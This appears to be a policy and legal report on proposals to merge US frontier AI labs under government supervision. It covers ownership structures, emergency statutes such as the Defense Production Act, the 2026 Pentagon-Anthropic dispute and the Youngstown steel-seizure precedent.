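# Consolidating private frontier AI companies into one supervised developer

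## What would consolidation mean, and who has proposed it?

Consolidating frontier AI means bringing the most advanced work of several competing companies under one organisation, which would decide which models to train and which to release. This supervised developer would answer to a government or an international body, regardless of who owned its shares. No government has tried this. Politicians, researchers and the head of at least one of the companies have raised the idea, mostly in the United States, where most of the companies are.

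A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and the finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, which is why guarding them is a large part of plans for consolidation. Weights fit on a few drives, so they are much easier to carry out of a building than compute, which means the chips and data centres used to train and run the models.

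Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Others use a stricter definition, under which a system must match or beat people in every kind of thinking. Several of the proposals below use AGI as their goal or trigger, so two people who back the same plan can disagree by years about when it should start.

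### Five degrees of joining together

1. Common supervision of separate firms. Government inspectors work inside each lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors work inside American power stations, and they can hold back a model. The labs go on competing for customers and staff.
2. A shared training facility. The labs keep their own researchers and products but run their largest training jobs in one guarded data centre, much as physicists from many universities share the accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. A committee allots the machine time.
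3. A joint venture. Each lab moves its frontier team, chips and weights into a new company and takes shares in it. Boeing and Lockheed Martin did this with their rocket-launch businesses in 2006, when they formed United Launch Alliance, and they stayed rivals in military aircraft.
4. A full merger. There is one board and one payroll, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini become product lines of the same firm. Unless somebody carves the labs out first, that firm also inherits Google's search engine.
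5. State ownership. The Treasury holds the shares, or a government department runs the labs as it would a weapons laboratory.

Common supervision does not amount to consolidation as long as the inspectors can only say no, because each firm still chooses what to train. A shared facility does amount to consolidation if the labs have nowhere else to train a large model, because the committee that schedules its use then decides which models exist. State ownership does not necessarily amount to consolidation. The French state owned three of the country's largest banks for decades and let them compete with one another.

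Ownership and control can be separated in other ways too. The US government owns Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, but a private contractor runs it. The Trump administration has pursued ownership and control separately in its deals with companies. It turned federal grants into a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that carries unusual power over the company's operations, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), an opinion piece that condemns both deals. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalisation" obscures the important questions, which are who holds the models, who can access them and who decides on their release. Its best example is from 2026, when the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had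 judged ready for the public, without owning the company.

### Who owns the labs now

Five American-owned labs matter most here, and they take different legal forms.

| Lab | Legal position | Who holds the economic interest | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Microsoft (about 27% in October 2025), the OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), staff and other investors; later funding rounds diluted these shares | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
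| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Founders, staff and investors, among them Amazon and Google | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of it |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google, whose parent Alphabet is a listed company | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's board; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes |
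| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of Meta, a listed company | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This structure gives the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic more room than an ordinary board to argue that joining a common project is part of their job. At both companies, the lab is nearly the whole business, so a buyer or state that acquired the company would be acquiring little besides the lab.

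A lab that is a division of a larger company has no shares of its own to buy. Alphabet or Meta would have to transfer staff contracts, chips, code and weights piece by piece, or an acquirer would have to buy an entire advertising giant to get its AI unit. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, which would involve a second government. xAI presents a different difficulty because it now shares a parent with a rocket manufacturer and a satellite network that the Pentagon relies on.

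Zuckerberg has enough votes to agree to a joint venture over the objections of most of Meta's other shareholders, or to block one that they wanted. At OpenAI, a foundation with roughly a quarter of the equity could do the same. Voluntary consolidation would therefore depend on a very small number of people.

### The proposals

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, wondered aloud at an AI conference in Washington whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and maybe Amazon, would serve national security. He noted that the United States had run one Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, not three. Warner's list includes both AI labs and the cloud companies that rent computing power to them, which makes sense because a merged lab would need data centres to train its models.

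In "The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, once officials grasped how close superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* summarises the plan as a consortium orchestrated by the government, which the labs and leading cloud providers would join voluntarily. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. On the scale above, this is closer to a joint venture with the state as senior partner than to nationalisation, although many readers took it for the latter. Aschenbrenner offered it as a forecast at least as much as a recommendation.

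In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its annual report. It called on Congress to give the executive branch multi-year contracting authority, with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also called for the defence secretary to give AI equipment the highest priority rating for defence supplies. But the proposal does not require a merger. The money could go to several labs at once and speed up all of them, which is quite different from what Warner had in mind.

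In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier written a report on AI risk for the State Department, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. The report examined what a government-backed project would need to succeed. It focused mostly on security, calling for data centres that could withstand Chinese sabotage and spying, and labs that could prevent theft of their model weights. Gladstone warned that operators might be unable to retrofit existing sites to that standard and would have to build in the protection from the start. It also wanted checks on whoever commanded the finished system, so that a project meant to beat a foreign rival did not give a few Americans unaccountable power. It treated whether to launch such a project as a separate, open question.

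In early 2026, while the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. He named no structure and made no offer, so the remark should not be read as a commitment. Casey Newton, a technology journalist quoted by Futurism, thought Altman did not want the government to take over the companies, at least for now.

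The most drastic demand came from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout in which the state would buy out investors at a generous price, as France did in the 1980s. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he clarified that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president prioritise and direct industrial output for national defence. It is very doubtful that the Act permits confiscation, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the state takes private property. Ackerman's concern is who owns the technology, and a government could follow his advice fully and still own several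 competing labs.

### Control without a takeover

Cheng and Katzke, two researchers in AI governance, argue, partly in reply to Aschenbrenner, that the United States will get what it wants through soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over companies that stay in private hands. They therefore think most of this discussion is misdirected. They list thirteen groups of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. The mildest form of government management, for example, is an advisory post inside a lab, while stronger forms include board seats and a say in appointing executives. Limits on development range from a duty to report large training runs, through prior approval of them, to a ban.

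They give three reasons why a full takeover is unlikely. First, American policymakers believe that private competition produced the country's lead and would fear losing that lead. Second, the practical and legal obstacles are enormous, since several of the parent companies are worth more than a trillion dollars each and have integrated their labs into the rest of their business. Third, the government can probably meet its security aims with a combination of less drastic measures, at far lower cost. They still consider total nationalisation possible as a last resort. They present their thesis as a prediction and do not endorse the measures.

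The first and third reasons have held up reasonably well. The second is an argument against buying Alphabet, but it has less force against a joint venture that takes in only the frontier teams, and Cheng and Katzke concede that nationalising the labs alone is more plausible. Their question also differs from Warner's, because most of their levers act on each company separately. Washington could use many of them and still have five labs racing one another. The exception is what they call a unified national AI agency, which would consolidate the labs by folding their main programmes into the federal government.

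By 2026 an essay in the Cairo Review described soft nationalisation as "already underway". It expected the government to start by gaining visibility into the labs through reporting and testing, and then to require official permission for some deployments. Operational integration would follow, with the labs running classified development streams and the state directing part of their capacity. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. A mid-2026 executive order fits the early part of this sequence. It rejected licensing for frontier models but created a voluntary 30-day route for labs to give the government access before release. The essay also names four events that could speed up the process: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models,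 and a Chinese breakthrough.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, which he identifies with equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. (Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalisation" more broadly, to include security rules and release controls.) Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try them against each other. Under state control, he thinks, officials would have to choose the firms and technical approaches in advance, and would choose badly. He prefers broad taxes and regulation that applies to everyone. His objection is strong against consolidation meant to speed up AI development, but weaker against consolidation meant to slow it down, because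 some loss of speed is then intended.

### The position in December 2026

The US government has so far chosen a milder measure than any of the five degrees. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI where the law allows. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, so the accord leaves out two of the companies on Warner's list.

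The accord's signatories promised four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the result, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The four layers also give no official the power to stop a training run or a release. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This principle is close to the opposite of consolidation, although the text also says that turning the steps into law may make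 sense in time.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal policy but does not license models or run labs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the government should play. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force's charter has it review how companies report breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Clayton's stated priority is speed, and he told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super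 Intelligence Task Force* explains that the Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November to organise its own AI enforcement and handle its dealings with Clayton's group.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories and set dates for some of the promises. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's list. The companies, which choose their own auditors, are to hire them and form their internal teams by 31 December 2026, and are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance.

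## Which emergency laws could a US president use?

The White House accord is not binding, so a president who wanted to force the labs to combine would need a law to act under. Congress has passed several laws that let the executive branch give orders to private companies, most of them written with factories in mind. The broadest is the Defense Production Act (DPA). Ackerman wanted to use it for confiscation, and a defence secretary has threatened to use it on an AI lab.

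### What the Defense Production Act covers

Three of the Act's original seven titles remain, and Title I contains the powers to compel. The simplest is the priority order, which makes a company perform a defence contract ahead of its other work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that agencies regularly use these orders, including for software. A lab that received one would have to serve the government first, but with the same model that everyone else gets. The Act exempts employment contracts from priority orders, so a president could not use one to make a researcher work for a particular lab.

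Title I also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract it does not want. Lawyers disagree about whether this power extends to products the company does not make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly and did not. Commerce Department regulations somewhat support Baker's view, since they let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

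The allocation power matters most for consolidation. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The Act defines "facilities" to include buildings and the services that go with using them, which clearly covers a data centre. The government used the power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War, and both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Presidents have rarely used it otherwise, so courts have said little about its limits.

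Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A fine that small would not deter Google, but the risk of prison might deter its executives.

Title III lets a president support companies with loans, purchases and promises to purchase, rather than giving them orders. The Trump administration has used it mainly for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has supported coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that an ever wider definition of national defence has turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Such a wide definition would help a president who wanted to include AI, but $1 billion would not go far when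 a single lab can be worth several hundred times as much.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a since-rescinded executive order that required AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Some Republicans called even that an overreach. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements among competitors, a provision the Trump administration invoked for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

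A president who wanted to consolidate the companies would want the powers in Title II of the original Act, which let the government requisition equipment, materials and facilities for defence in return for compensation. Congress let that title lapse in 1953. The remaining titles let the government redirect a company's output, and perhaps the use of its buildings, but they don't plainly authorise transferring the company itself. To do that, a president would need another statute or would have to claim a power to act without one, as Truman did with the steel mills in 1952.

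### Is the Act still in force?

Title I and Title III expire together unless Congress renews them. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that the latest extension would end that September. The administration kept using the Act after September. Roll Call reports that it announced $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline on 19 October, a few days after the Energy Department promised up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia.

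New awards under Title III suggest that Congress extended the expiring titles, but this evidence is indirect and does not establish a new end date. The $1 billion fund remains available until 30 September 2027, but that date does not determine how long the power to compel lasts. The status of Title I in late 2026 is therefore uncertain, and a president could not enforce a Title I order issued during a lapse. The provisions on voluntary agreements and on immunity for companies that obey an order do not expire.

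### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out these facts, which the two sides mostly did not dispute.

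On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second implies that they cannot do without it.

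Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth never invoked the DPA. On 4 March, the day after he formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

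Hegseth used two supply-chain statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California it won a preliminary injunction on 26 March and a final ruling on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the first statute, section 3252 of title 10, covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" and that Anthropic did not fit that description. It also found that the section does not allow a boycott by all defence contractors. The court ruled that the punishment was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and that the government had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

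The government did better in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement during "an active military conflict". On 25 September, the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

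The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor could now be designated if it enforced restrictions the government disliked.

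The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on section 3252, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed its action to the company's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the contract dispute and so found no First Amendment violation. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

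A supply-chain designation is close to the opposite of nationalisation, because it drives a lab's customers away and gives the government no control over the lab's weights, staff or chips. A president could still threaten a reluctant lab with designation to press it to join a consortium, since the lab could lose a lot of revenue. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical of the claimed damage to the company's reputation, noting that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. But Lin's injunction had blocked some of the measures for most of that time, so the valuation is weak evidence that a lab could withstand all of them.

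### An old product on new terms, or a new product?

Hegseth's unused threat matters more for consolidation than the one he carried out. Rozenshtein argues that its legality would have depended on what Hegseth demanded. The Pentagon might have asked for the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this is an existing product on different terms, and the allocation power explicitly covers conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, although the wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

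A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's one textual argument is that the definition of "services" in the Defense Production Act (DPA) includes the development of critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders. The DPA expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

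Forced retraining also raises a First Amendment objection, because the government generally cannot make people express views they reject. If deciding how a model responds is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's choice of what to print, then forcing a company to train away its model's refusals compels the company to speak. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The Anthropic rulings don't settle the question, since they concerned punishment for the company's public statements.

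For consolidation, the objection is strongest against an order about what a model must be like. It is much weaker against an order about chips, because lending a data centre is not a form of expression. A government that took the computing power and left the trailing labs' models alone would largely avoid the objection.

Rozenshtein also points out that Hegseth could succeed without winning in court if the threat was credible enough to change behaviour. Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic, the only company the threat was aimed at, did not give in.

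### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most American sanctions. A president can use it after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The risk of China stealing a lab's weights might qualify, but the risk of harm from an American lab's own model fits the foreign-threat requirement much less well.

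The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Foreign investors hold shares in several of the labs, and the president could freeze those shares. But shareholders don't own a company's data centres, so a small foreign stake is a weak justification for controlling the whole business. The president can confiscate property outright only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and then only from foreigners who took part.

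The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the president to "regulate" imports, and Trump read this as a power to impose tariffs on most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before they accept that Congress gave the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and the other three in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

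An order to merge the labs under the DPA would face the same difficulty. The government would be claiming that the word "allocate" includes the power to combine some of the most valuable companies in the world, a power Congress has never clearly granted. The government would have a better answer than it had on tariffs, since the DPA exists to direct private industry and Congress plainly meant to authorise some compulsion. It could also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent, which argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. But these arguments help less the further an order goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

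### Laws that allow possession of a plant

Two older laws go further than the DPA, because they let the government physically take over a factory.

The president can use Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the peacetime draft law, without a war. If he decides that national security requires prompt delivery of certain goods, he can order them from any company able to make them. If the company refuses, he can take possession of its plant and run it, paying compensation. However, the section covers only articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, which excludes ChatGPT. A model built solely for the military would come closer to qualifying, although it is debatable whether software that runs on somebody else's servers is an "article".

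The industrial mobilisation power in title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the president order necessary products from industry and take over a plant whose owner refuses the order or will not supply at a reasonable price. The government could argue that the fighting with Iran in 2026 meets the condition, though the law does not specify whether an undeclared war counts. The power covers plants that can make arms or "necessary supplies" for the forces. A data centre that runs targeting software might qualify, but a laboratory where researchers design future models is much harder to describe as a plant.

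Both laws are poorly suited to consolidation because a lab could keep its plant by filling the government's order. The government could also hold a seized plant only as long as it needed the goods, and the shareholders would still own the company afterwards.

### Laws that keep technology from spreading

The Commerce Department can impose export controls without a declared emergency. A 2018 statute lets it require a licence before sensitive technology leaves the country, and it can do this by writing to a single company. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has similar protection. Controls on model weights and training methods could therefore keep many of a lab's researchers away from its best work, and could obstruct Google DeepMind's transfers of weights and methods between California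 and London. They would not stop an American company from selling a model to Americans.

Because of this limit, it is unclear which statute, if any, supported the June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5. Judging from what the law allows, export controls are the most plausible candidate, because a company that cannot reliably separate foreign users from American ones may have to block everyone. The DPA is a poor fit, since its powers concern getting goods to the government, not withholding them from the public, and a supply-chain designation affects only government work. Anthropic might also have complied with a request it could lawfully have refused, in which case the episode shows the government's influence but little about its legal powers.

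The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower. It lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing the patent application would harm national security, but the government must compensate the inventor for resulting losses. Orders last a year at a time, or longer during a war or declared emergency. Labs mostly keep their training methods secret, so the government often has no application to act on. The Act would also make consolidation slightly harder, because a secrecy order limits whom the inventor may tell.

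### A worked example

Suppose a leading lab has a Pentagon contract to train a military model and needs more computing power. Title I is in force, and the president orders a trailing lab to hand over 80 percent of its data-centre capacity for six months, with the leading lab paying for it.

1. The government gives the leading lab's contract a priority rating. The text clearly supports this. The rules then require the leading lab to pass the rating on to its suppliers, so it can place a priority order for computing time with the trailing lab.
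2. The trailing lab must accept the order. This depends on its business. Google rents computing to outside customers, so the order would be for an existing service. A lab that uses all its chips itself can answer that it does not sell computing time, and the regulations let it refuse unless the Commerce Department overrides them.
3. The department allocates the capacity directly. The word "facilities" supports this. But the department's own regulations reserve allocation for cases in which priority orders are not enough, and they say that no company should have to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Taking 80 percent from one lab and nothing from its rivals looks disproportionate. The department could rewrite the regulations, or take capacity from every trailing lab, which would serve consolidation better anyway.
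4. The trailing lab's customers lose their service and sue. The Act protects a company from damages when obeying an order makes it break other contracts.
5. The trailing lab hands over its weights and code. The support here is thin. The Act's definition of "materials" includes some technical information, which gives government lawyers something to cite. But no lab sells its best weights to a direct competitor, so this would be a demand for a new product.
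6. The trailing lab's researchers move to the leading lab. The text does not support this, and the exemption for employment contracts points the other way.
7. The leading lab's board takes control of the trailing lab, or receives its shares. Nothing in the Act provides for this.

The order could leave the trailing lab unable to train a large model for six months, but the lab would keep its researchers, its weights and its right to resume training when the order ended.

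## Could a president seize the companies without Congress?

A president who wanted to take over a lab itself, and not just use its chips for six months, would have to rely on the Constitution rather than the emergency statutes. Harry Truman did this in April 1952, when he seized most of the American steel industry during the Korean War. Within eight weeks, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which is still the leading case on what a president may do to private companies without Congress.

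### The steel seizure

The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951, and the union threatened to strike. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union stayed at work while it waited. In March the board proposed a settlement that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The companies wanted a large price increase, which Truman thought would wreck his controls on inflation. The union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running.

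Very little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told each company's president to stay on as operating manager for the United States. The companies went on collecting and spending money in their own names, and Truman's order let them pay dividends. Sawyer mainly gained the power to set wages and working conditions. The order also said he would return each mill once the government no longer needed it. A president who seized five AI labs on these terms would leave each under its existing chief executive and would still have to combine them.

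The companies sued immediately. The next day one district judge refused to intervene, but on 30 April a second judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended that order within hours. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman on 2 June by six votes to three. Truman returned the mills, and 560,000 steelworkers walked out. They stayed out for 53 days and settled on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

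### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes at the time allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. Its lawyers called the requisition power in one of the statutes, the original Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

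Black found no such power in the Constitution either. He wrote that command of the armed forces does not let a president take private property to stop a labour dispute from halting production, and that the duty to see the laws faithfully executed applies only where there is a law to execute. Like a statute, Truman's order announced a policy, gave reasons for it and authorised an official to write further rules, but only Congress had the power to adopt that policy.

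Black's rule would settle most arguments about AI labs, because a president could not seize them without a statute. But the other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and several took a more flexible view. Louis Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, an encyclopaedia entry on the case, counts only Black and William Douglas as insisting on specific authority. Later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's opinion, which sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject.

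1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then at its weakest, and he can win only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

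Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category. He found that Congress had already covered the seizure of private property in three laws, the Selective Service Act, the Defense Production Act and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, and that Truman had followed none of their procedures. Several other justices gave particular weight to the Taft-Hartley Act, which deals with strikes, because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power while writing it. The House voted down, by more than three to one, an amendment letting the president seize industries where a stoppage threatened public health or security. The Act instead provided for an 80-day pause in a strike, during which Congress could decide whether the crisis called for a seizure law.

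Although the Act did not forbid seizure, Justice Felix Frankfurter treated the rejected amendment as if Congress had written a prohibition into it. Congress had passed seizure laws at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits, so he reasoned that it knew how to grant the power and had deliberately withheld it. Truman might have come close to winning if Congress had never addressed the subject. Three justices would have upheld the seizure despite the Act, and Justice Tom Clark thought that when Congress had not legislated, a president's power depended on how grave the emergency was.

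Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote for those three, and complained that the majority had reduced the president to a "messenger-boy". American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and the defence secretary swore that a stoppage would immediately cut weapons production. The companies did not dispute his evidence. Truman had reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and had twice said that it could overrule him. Vinson therefore saw the seizure as a way to prevent disaster until Congress decided, much as a judge freezes a situation until trial.

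Vinson had a good answer to the charge that Truman was defying Congress, but he had more trouble showing that Truman had no lawful alternative. Clark observed that government lawyers never explained why they had not used the Selective Service Act, which let the government place compulsory orders and seize the plants of companies that didn't comply. The procedure could be very fast, as when the War Department served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enamelware manufacturer in September 1918 and seized its plant the same day.

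### Earlier seizures

Presidents had long taken over businesses in emergencies, as Truman's lawyers argued, but usually with a statute to cite or during a declared war.

| Seizure | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington, 1861 | No statute at the time; Congress passed one in 1862 |
| Most of the country's railways, 1917 | A 1916 statute on wartime transport |
| Eleven industrial facilities, First World War | Statutes, or a claim to be acting under them |
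| North American Aviation's plant in California, June 1941 | Constitutional powers, with a general appeal to existing statutes |
| Coal mines, May 1943 | Presidential war powers, weeks before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | The War Labor Disputes Act, as an appeals court read it |
| Steel mills, 1952 | No statute |

The railway seizure most resembles consolidation. Woodrow Wilson put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of lines that had competed for decades, and McAdoo ran them as one network with shared wagons and terminals. Congress set the terms in a further act in 1918, and the companies got their lines back in March 1920. The United States has therefore run competing companies as one system and later separated them, but it did so under a statute and during a declared war.

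Franklin Roosevelt made 12 seizures before the War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943 gave him a general power to take over struck plants. In *Youngstown*, U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether these seizures established a presidential power. Frankfurter found that existing law had authorised three of them and that six more came after Congress declared war. He considered the remaining three, all made between June and December 1941, too few to establish such a power. Vinson thought the seizures showed a power that both Congress and the courts had accepted.

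Jackson had publicly defended one of the three seizures, that of North American Aviation, when he was Roosevelt's attorney general, and Vinson quoted his words back at him. Jackson replied that the plant was under contract to the government, contained government-owned machinery, and had owners who had all but consented. He added that his "earlier partisan advocacy" should not bind him as a judge.

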